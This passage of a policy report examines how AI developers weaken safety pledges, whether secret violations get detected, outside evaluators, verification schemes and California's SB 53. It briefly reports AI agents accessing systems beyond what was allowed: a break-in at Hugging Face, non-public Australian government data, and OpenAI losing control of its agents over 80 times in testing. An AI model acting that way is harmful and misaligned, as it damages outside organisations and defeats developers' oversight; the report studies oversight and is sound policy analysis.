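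In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to protect against. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the relevant danger was large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, not an employee stealing the model. It published this reason and a marked-up text, but it called the revision "minor" even though the revision made the standard easier to meet.

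Google's best-known change concerned how AI is used rather than how it is tested. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It deleted the list in February 2025. Google announced that it had updated its principles, and two executives wrote about global competition and the need for democracies to lead in AI. But they focused on the new principles, and journalists drew attention to the deleted list.

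Secretly breaking its pledge would have helped Google little here, since its new customers had to know about the change. The same applies to the other developers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military applications and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

| Change | How the company presented it | Closest description |
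|---|---|---|
| Anthropic widens its escape clause (October 2024) | Not listed among the notable changes | Quiet revision |
| Anthropic extends the interval between tests (October 2024) | Announced together with its own missed deadline | Announced revision after a small breach |
| Google deletes its list of excluded uses (February 2025) | Announced an update without dwelling on the deletion | Quiet revision |
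| Anthropic drops its promise to define tests a level ahead (March 2025) | Explained in the changelog but missing from the website summary | Quiet revision |
| Anthropic narrows its security standard (May 2025) | Explained and marked up, but called minor | Between an announced and a quiet revision |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (February 2026) | Announced with reasons | Open withdrawal |

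Anthropic appears so often partly because it keeps old versions online and logs its changes. A company that simply replaced the file would be much harder to include. Still, the table suggests that how openly a company changes a pledge depends on the size of the change as well as the company's character. A changed footnote can go unnoticed, but people would notice if a famous promise disappeared, and a company that tried to hide the removal would probably be accused of deceit as well as retreat.

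### What rivals' frameworks say about rivals

Other developers had already made their promises depend on what their competitors did. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and make sure the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It announced the clause when it published the framework.

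Google DeepMind's condition is broader. The company wrote in its 2025 framework that some safeguards achieve little unless the whole industry adopts them, and that whether it adopts them may depend on what others do. It did not promise to announce a decision to withhold safeguards. Meta's 2025 framework has no such clause, but its definition of risk has a similar effect. Meta puts a model in the highest risk category only if it would uniquely enable someone to cause a catastrophe, so once a rival had released an equally capable model, Meta could argue that its own model no longer belonged there.

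Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's withdrawal as an excuse to lower their own commitments. Companies had already started weakening their commitments before that withdrawal. Anthropic widened its escape clause in October 2024, and the conditions at Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all appeared by the end of 2025. Anthropic may have influenced the others in 2024 and followed them in 2026, or all four may have responded separately to the same competition.

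### Four developers in one index

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strong action on AI risks, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached specified danger thresholds. Some of the companies cited competitors as a reason. The institute's reviewers called this moving the goalposts and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

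Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The evidence ran to 3 June, so it included the first four versions of Anthropic's new policy but not the break-ins and pauses that began in July. The institute published the average grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

"Weakened or voided" covers very different acts. Anthropic dropped its central promise, while OpenAI added a clause under which it might later relax its requirements. The institute's recommendations reflect this difference. It urges Anthropic to reverse its retreat and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" on pause commitments, but its main recommendations to OpenAI and Meta include no such reversal. The finding is good evidence that pause pledges became weaker at several leading companies, but not that all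 four withdrew to the same extent.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action and that several panel members share its concerns. This matters more for the grades than for the finding on pledges, because readers can check that finding against the frameworks. The French developer Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises companies that release their models for others to modify.

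The institute also observed that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all begun to support the option of slowing or pausing. Each made this conditional on other well-resourced companies in several countries stopping at the same time, under terms that outsiders could verify, and none offered to move first. The companies had replaced a promise each could keep by itself with one that takes effect only if nearly everybody agrees.

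### What did openness cost?

If companies faced serious consequences for openly abandoning a pledge, Anthropic should have faced them. It had made the best-known pledge, told people the pledge was serious, and withdrew publicly.

Anthropic kept first place in the index with a C+, the same overall grade as in the previous edition. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for its safety framework |
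|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− |

Reviewers who condemned the withdrawal still gave Anthropic the best grade for its framework. They may have thought a weakened policy with detailed reports was better than what its competitors had. The index also gives credit for publication, so a company that withdraws a pledge openly and explains why can regain some of the points it loses. Anthropic's unchanged overall grade does not prove that the withdrawal made no difference, because the grade might otherwise have risen and the institute added two indicators in this edition.

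There seems to be no public record of anyone resigning from Anthropic over version 3.0. The researchers who left later in the year gave broader reasons, or reports of their departures did not mention the policy. This is weak evidence that employees were content, since many own valuable shares and some unhappy potential recruits would never have applied. Thomas stayed, though he wrote that he felt something like grief for the original policy.

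No major customer is known to have left over it either. Anthropic's revenue kept rising steeply throughout 2026, and investors were eager enough to support a stock market listing in November. But Anthropic's models were also improving quickly, and demand for them could have hidden a loss of customers who cared about the pledge. To measure what the withdrawal cost Anthropic, we would need to know how the company would have done if it had kept its promise, and no comparable developer kept such a promise.

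The US government penalised Anthropic in 2026 for other reasons. The company lost a Pentagon contract because it insisted on limits on the use of its model for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In June the Commerce Department ordered it, on national security grounds, to suspend a newly released model. The loss of the contract was a punishment for keeping a restriction, which is the opposite of an exit cost. In the payoff comparison, it belongs with the political attacks on banks that stayed in their climate alliance.

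Critics reported a loss of trust. Thezvi expects it to make future agreements harder, both between developers and between developers and governments, and one of his readers no longer took any of Anthropic's statements at face value. Similarly, Schmidt found that after a state lawfully left a treaty, its treaty partners cooperated less with it for years. Anthropic would see such a loss when it next offered a rival a promise in return for holding back, rather than in its revenue.

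The same reader was distressed that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its promises more than they punished OpenAI, which he thought had never taken safety seriously. If other developers see the same pattern, they have a reason to promise less.

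## How likely is a secret violation by an AI developer to be discovered?

Anthropic suffered little measurable loss when it openly dropped its promise to pause. A developer considering a secret violation instead needs to know how likely it is to be caught. We can't reliably estimate this from the known cases, but we can judge how much of each promise outsiders can check, who else might notice a breach, and whether those people are free to report it.

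### Which promises can outsiders check?

The ratings below are judgements based on how the disputes of 2023 to 2026 came to light.

| What the company promises | Visibility to outsiders | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| To publish a document, such as a safety framework | High | Anyone can see whether it exists and when it appeared |
| To test a model before release | Partial | The company usually publishes a report, and outside testers know whether they received the model, but few people know which version it tested or when |
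| To test it well | Low | A score doesn't show how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous abilities |
| To protect model weights from theft | Very low | Details of the defences would help attackers, so companies have reason to keep them private, and a theft may go unnoticed |
| To control models used inside the company | Very low, unless a model affects someone outside | No customer uses these models, and only the company has the records of what they do |
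| To spend a set share of its resources on safety | Very low | Only the company knows how it divides its computing power, and it decides what counts as safety |

A developer is therefore least likely to be caught breaking promises about security, internal use and spending. Promises about security and internal use are also among the most important, because a model that is stolen or escapes from a research environment can do harm without ever going on sale.

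### Company documents

Most of a company's critics compare its rules with its own reports. This takes little money and nobody's permission, but it works only if the reports exist. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* noted that some companies' reports had been missing when a model was released, had appeared months later, or had never appeared at all. Gallagher points out that even when a critic finds a mismatch, no independent body can settle the dispute before the model is released.

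Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, for example six months after making a promise, what they have done about it and whether it changed their behaviour. These reports would fill many gaps, but readers couldn't tell whether a company had left something out, because it would be reporting on itself.

### Employees and the agreements that silenced them

A developer's employees can together see nearly everything in the table. For years, OpenAI employees risked losing money if they talked about it after they left. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed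 and had not known about the threat to employees' shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the promise not to criticise it.

Such an agreement hinders detection most when somebody resigns over a broken pledge, because the person with the most to reveal then has the most to lose. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking developers to give up these agreements and let employees raise concerns anonymously. They also noted that whistleblower protection mostly covers reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Breaking a voluntary pledge is usually legal, so an employee who reported it might have had no protection.

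California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, closes part of that gap. It protects employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, to the authorities or to managers who can act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law requires these developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so a covered employee can now report a breach of one. The protection doesn't cover talking to a reporter. It also doesn't cover reporting that a company broke a promise made only in a speech or blog post, unless breaking it threatens a catastrophe.

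Employees may still doubt that they can safely talk to outside organisations. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

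OpenAI replied that all three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduced the company's statement, which also claimed a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI did not say what the breach was, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Outsiders can't tell which account is right.

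The researchers feared that their former colleagues would now be afraid to speak. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, and their safest course is to tell evaluators less. But the dismissals made national news within days, so firing people to keep them quiet may draw more attention to what they know.

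### Journalists

Employees can reach the public anonymously through journalists. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI staff worried about the speed of releases and did not have enough time to complete tests properly. Readers of the published results could not have discovered such a problem with the quality of testing.

Journalists can report some stories without a leak. The head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which handles catastrophic risks, left that role in 2025 without a public announcement. He mentioned it on LinkedIn about three weeks later, and Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported it the next day. When asked, OpenAI confirmed the change and said it had reorganised the work.

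Journalists can't force a company to hand over documents or let them into its laboratory. Their reports often show that employees were worried, but not that the company broke a particular promise. A reporter also needs a source who recognises the breach, and an engineer who skips a test may never have read the pledge that required it.

### People outside the company who are affected

The owner of a damaged computer system can complain without anyone's permission. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

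A 2026 incident involving a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, came to light much more slowly. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between ten days and almost six weeks later. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If this was the same incident, OpenAI told the government at least ten weeks after it happened.

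OpenAI disclosed an incident, and nobody has proved that it violated a pledge. The company was reviewing months of its agents' activity at the time and may have needed a while to establish what had happened. The delay matters because an organisation may not notice that an AI agent has entered its systems, and then depends on the developer to find and report the intrusion.

A government can speed up discovery by demanding information. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in October. By November, according to his complaint, OpenAI had told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these cases itself. They are not confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations. Bonta argues that the true extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered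 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI's spokesperson called its response "extensive and transparent" and said the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

None of this helps uncover violations that do no damage. If a developer skips a promised test and the model turns out to be harmless, nobody outside the company has a reason to investigate.

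### Testers who need permission to publish

Developers have hired or invited outside testers for years. OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that it had given testers, including METR and Apollo Research, early versions of o3 as well as the versions it was preparing to launch. Such testers could notice if a company released a different model from the one they examined. But because they were there to study the model, they learned little about whether the company was keeping its other promises.

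Outside evaluators also may not be free to report what they find. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers knew that OpenAI had approved the text but not whether it had asked for changes.

METR has had broader access when reviewing Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. For a review of part of the February 2026 Risk Report, METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This access let METR judge whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusions. Such a review is closer to an audit, though Anthropic still chose the subject by writing the report.

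### Checking the company as well as the model

A third-party compliance review could uncover a secret violation, because an outsider examines whether a developer is following its own safety framework. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Aidan Homewood, Sophie Williams and colleagues discuss how to design such a review, including who conducts it, which records and employees the reviewer can consult, and how much the public learns. They expect reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but also to cost money, create security risks and possibly damage a company's reputation. The risk to its reputation would also deter a company from secretly violating its commitments.

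Anthropic's October 2024 policy promised a review of this kind about once a year. The review would check whether Anthropic had followed the main procedures, not whether the results were good. The reviewer could therefore discover that a test never took place, but would have no reason to object to a weak test.

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, has proposed a more thorough approach. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank that wants every leading developer to undergo outside audits. He announced it in *The Launch of AVERI*, together with *Frontier AI Auditing*, a long paper by contributors from dozens of organisations. The paper defines an audit as a rigorous check of a developer's practices and its safety and security claims by a third party with secure access to confidential information. An audit should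 cover internal use of models, information security and how the company makes safety decisions, all of which outsiders can barely see at present.

The paper grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels. At Level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time with limited access, which Fortune (2026) compares to the outside testing developers already use. At Level 4, they check continuously and use methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. An auditor who relies on what the company chooses to hand over will mostly catch honest mistakes rather than secret violations.

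The industry has been more reserved about outside assessment. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) left broader auditing out of its description of members' practices in this area, and said that outside assessments can complement but not replace a company's own safety work. Gallagher supports independent audits but doubts they are enough. If a company writes rules that are easy to follow, an auditor will truthfully report that it follows them.

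### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Amodei also said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

According to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, both companies then sought strict control over what evaluators could publish, and were still seeking it on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have become more flexible.

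On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Separate studies, mostly of whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's tests and monitoring would catch it if they didn't |
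| Access | Company computers, office space and internal tools, roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, records and staff, with different terms for each organisation |
| Main limits | No customer data or legally privileged material, and usually no details of model architecture | No access to internal Slack messages, and limits on which employees some assessors may talk to |
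| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified | OpenAI can redact confidential information, and some assessors face further limits |

Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the details of METR's arrangement. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, is at an early stage in its work with Anthropic.

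Apollo's terms at OpenAI are the most detailed. A team of six will work there for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from the reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes these terms and adds that Transluce has only six weeks for its first study and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

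Critics argue that OpenAI has not delivered the employee-like access Altman promised. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The promise was itself a voluntary pledge, and outsiders can check it unusually well because the assessors have published some of their terms. Under those terms, the assessors have much less access than an employee, though OpenAI may still extend it.

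It is less clear who pays the evaluators, because neither developer seems to have published the financial terms of the new arrangements. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and to be financially independent of it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. Goodfire sells its tools to companies, and its work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than an auditor.

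Anthropic compares its programme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported. Bank examiners, however, work for the government, and a bank cannot choose them or send them away. Anthropic and OpenAI select their evaluators, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual team members too. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.)

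Relying on developers for invitations can affect what evaluators write. After investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. In the inspection game, this worry reduces what an inspector gains by catching a violation, even if the developer never makes a threat.

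A separate pilot at OpenAI last summer had stricter terms. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

METR has the best chance of finding a hidden violation in its current position at Anthropic, where it can examine the company's practices and publish its view of them. thezvi observes that none of the four assessments at OpenAI is meant to check whether the company keeps its own commitments. An assessor could still discover a broken promise, for example if Apollo found that a promised safeguard had been switched off during internal use. But assessors who can speak freely only to approved employees, and can't read what other employees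 write to each other, are less likely to discover anything they weren't sent to find.

### When inspection reveals too much

The companies' worry about secrets closely parallels a problem in arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why states so often pay for an arms race when both sides would be better off agreeing to limit their weapons. A state will accept limits only if it can check that its rival is keeping them. But inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also learn where the weapons are and how to destroy them, which could leave the inspected state less safe than it was without an agreement.

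An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but no more than each side will tolerate. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms races between the world wars and during the Cold War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government had reason to fear that inspections thorough enough to prove it had disarmed would also help the United States attack or overthrow it. On this argument, a state may refuse inspectors even if it has nothing to hide about its weapons.

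An AI developer that admits outside evaluators puts its trade secrets and its security at risk. Evaluators who study how a model was trained may learn techniques that a rival would value, and those who check how the model weights are protected learn where the protection is weak. A company's refusal to admit evaluators is therefore only weak evidence that it is cheating. The risk is small for some promises, such as a promise to test a model before release, because confirming that the test took place reveals very little. It is greatest for promises about security and internal research, which are already the hardest for outsiders to observe.

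Companies have an advantage over hostile states because their inspector doesn't have to be a rival. A neutral evaluator can examine their secrets and publish only a conclusion. But METR and Apollo work with competing developers, so Anthropic usually withholds details of its model architecture and keeps its METR team's work from METR's other researchers. During OpenAI's summer pilot, the evaluators worked under escort on devices that never left the building. Such precautions make access easier to grant, but employees may be less frank with an evaluator when a company escort is present.

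### Could states verify limits on AI?

If governments agreed to restrict AI, inspecting data centres for violations could expose both military and commercial secrets. Researchers have looked for ways to check what happens in a data centre without revealing everything, and most of these methods start with the hardware. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, so inspectors could track where the chips are. They would then have to find out what the chips are being used for, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or serve ordinary customers.

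In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for checking how a model was trained. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model's weights, and the developer would keep an account of the data and code it used. An inspector could then repeat small parts of the training and see whether the results matched the saved weights. Checking how someone uses a finished model requires different evidence, such as a sample of the inputs and outputs. A facility that both sides trust could run those inputs again on the declared model and compare the outputs.

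*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. A violator would have to get past several layers at once, so a flaw in one would not ruin the whole system. But much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested against attempts to defeat it. The layers that rely on people may also work badly in a country that treats whistleblowers as traitors.

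Ben Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), they conclude that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, although some would require large investments. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart suggest that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. That would make an agreement possible sooner, but if Coe and Vaynman are right, this is the kind of access rival governments would be most reluctant to grant.

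## How do laws that hold companies to their own safety policies change the choice?

Verification makes a secret violation easier to find, and a law can make it more expensive. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law sets no safety standards of its own, so each developer decides what its framework promises. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the idea behind the law: companies have most of the expertise, so they design the safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies have the power to check their claims.

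### What SB 53 requires

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Its framework must address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping control.

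SB 53 requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a developer can comply by accurately describing a weak safeguard and applying it.

With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework. This makes violations harder to hide. A developer that skipped a promised test can leave it out of the summary, where a critic may notice the gap, or falsely claim to have run it. The false claim would break the law again, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it and whether the developer follows its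 framework.

Outsiders learn much less about internal use. The developer sends a summary of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center offers a confidential channel for these summaries, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

SB 53's special protection for whistleblowers covers only staff who work on serious risks, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments that narrowed this group. But California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of the law to the authorities. A developer that breaks its own safety framework now breaks the law, so an engineer outside the safety team can report it too. Staff in the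 narrower group have an additional advantage in court, because once they show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

### Legal to change, illegal to ignore

SB 53 treats the ways of abandoning a pledge very differently.

| What the developer does | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
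| Secretly fails to follow its framework | Unlawful, and a false claim of compliance is a further violation |
| Relies on a contested reading | Depends on whether a court accepts the reading |
| Quietly makes a material change to the text | Unlawful unless it conspicuously publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days |
| Openly drops a promise | Lawful if it publishes the new text and a justification |
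| Openly breaks a promise that still stands | Unlawful, even if it admits the breach |

SB 53 requires a developer to always have some framework, but lets it drop any particular promise. In the payoff comparison, the law raises the penalty for being caught, P, and barely changes what a company loses by withdrawing openly, X. That should move some companies from secret violation to open withdrawal.

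The 30 days start when the developer makes the change, so it might weaken a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change a month later. A prosecutor could answer that the developer was still bound by the published version until it published a replacement, and the law's text doesn't settle which reading is right.

SB 53 does not define a "material" change. Anthropic widened its competitor clause in 2024 without listing this among the notable changes. If it made such a change today to a framework the law covers, it would have to publish a reason, unless it could argue that widening the clause was not material.

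The law excuses a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but this exception covers only statements. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI might escape liability for saying it had complied and still face a fine for not complying.

Many pledges are not covered by the law. A promise to spend a fifth of a company's computing power on safety, or to give a British institute early access, becomes binding only if the company includes it in its framework.

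### How far can a fine of $1 million go?

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. If a developer thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of paying the maximum, the expected penalty is $300,000.

The alternative might be to delay a release by four weeks to finish the promised tests. Suppose the developer earns $20 billion a year, about what Gallagher reported for Anthropic in early 2026, and the new model would add 5 per cent. The release is then worth $1 billion a year, or about $2.7 million a day. If the developer never recovers the lost sales, the delay costs it about $77 million in revenue, more than 250 times the expected fine. The 5 per cent is an assumption, but the delay would cost more than the expected fine even if the figure were much lower. The expected fine alone would outweigh a four-week delay only if the release were worth less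 than about $4 million a year, which is under 1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest developer the law covers.

If the $77 million corresponds to the saving of 8 in the earlier payoff comparison, the fine adds about 0.1 to P. Secret violation then beats leaving at any detection probability below 33.1 per cent, rather than below 33.3 per cent.

SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a prosecutor might count several. Nolan reported that penalties could reach millions of dollars, depending on how serious a violation was and how long it lasted. If the company in the example had a 30 per cent chance of paying, the state would need to seek more than 250 maximum fines to match the cost of the delay.

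Publishing a document on time or reporting an incident may cost a developer less than $300,000, so the fine alone gives it a reason to comply. The fine is too small to do the same for a long test or a pause. For those duties, the deterrent has to come mainly from the other consequences of an official finding that the company broke its word, such as lost customers, departing employees, or further lawsuits.

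### Promising less

A company can reduce its legal risk without improving its conduct by writing a framework that is easy to follow. Critics think Anthropic has done this. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic named its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the existing practice the law would formalise. But shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the legal requirement and kept the better-known policy voluntary.

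According to Gallagher of the Midas Project, the legally binding promises in Anthropic's compliance framework are much vaguer than its detailed promises, which have no legal force. The framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She says Anthropic is treating legislation as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments" and expects other companies to do the same.

Anthropic explains the division differently, saying that the compliance framework is for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the voluntary policy describes what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes further than the law. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic adds that it wants to keep the document focused on its most important measures and address differing legal requirements elsewhere. The difference in scope gives this explanation some support, since the compliance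 framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats, which version 3.0 left out, even if the framework demands less.

In the same explanation, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". A little over two months later, it dropped its promise to pause. This does not contradict the assurance, because the promise was in the voluntary policy and Anthropic withdrew it openly. But the assurance was narrow, since SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from abandoning its most demanding commitment and might not have required it to announce the change.

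Anthropic's voluntary policy may not be fully separate from its compliance framework. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls them, so a prosecutor could argue that the voluntary policy also qualifies. Even if that argument failed, the law's ban on misleading statements covers everything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could ignore its voluntary policy without breaking its compliance framework, but it couldn't lawfully claim to be following the policy when it wasn't.

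It is hard to say how much of this the law caused. A $1 million fine is too small to explain much caution on its own, though a company's lawyers may also worry about lawsuits that could follow a violation. If California had made the voluntary policy binding, Anthropic might have weakened that policy sooner.

Gallagher proposes that someone other than the companies write the standards. In American accounting, a specialist nonprofit supervised by a federal regulator writes the rules that companies' auditors apply. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which a government would set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Gallagher reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball sees an advantage in SB 53's lack of detailed rules, because the technology changes too quickly for officials to define the best standard. Her proposal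 partly answers that objection because technical experts would write the rules, but no such body exists yet for AI.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Two other states have followed California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and considers this the right start for a technology that detailed rules can't keep up with. New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident, instead of California's 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

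Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, which neither of the other laws does. If the auditors can see internal records, the audits could matter more than New York's higher fine. In the payoff comparison, secret violation is better for the company than open withdrawal only when the probability of detection is below one third, so an audit that raised it from 20 to 50 per cent would change the company's choice without a higher penalty. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made audits compulsory, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

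The European Union has gone further by backing voluntary commitments with a legal duty. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do so. Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to write a safety framework, give it to the EU's AI Office and report on their models.

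A company that signs the code has a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. One that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must show compliance by other means and can expect more questions from regulators. A company can also sign only part of the code, as xAI did with the safety and security chapter. A signer that later left the code would be in much the same position as Meta. It would still be subject to the Act, just as X remained subject to the Digital Services Act after it left the disinformation code.

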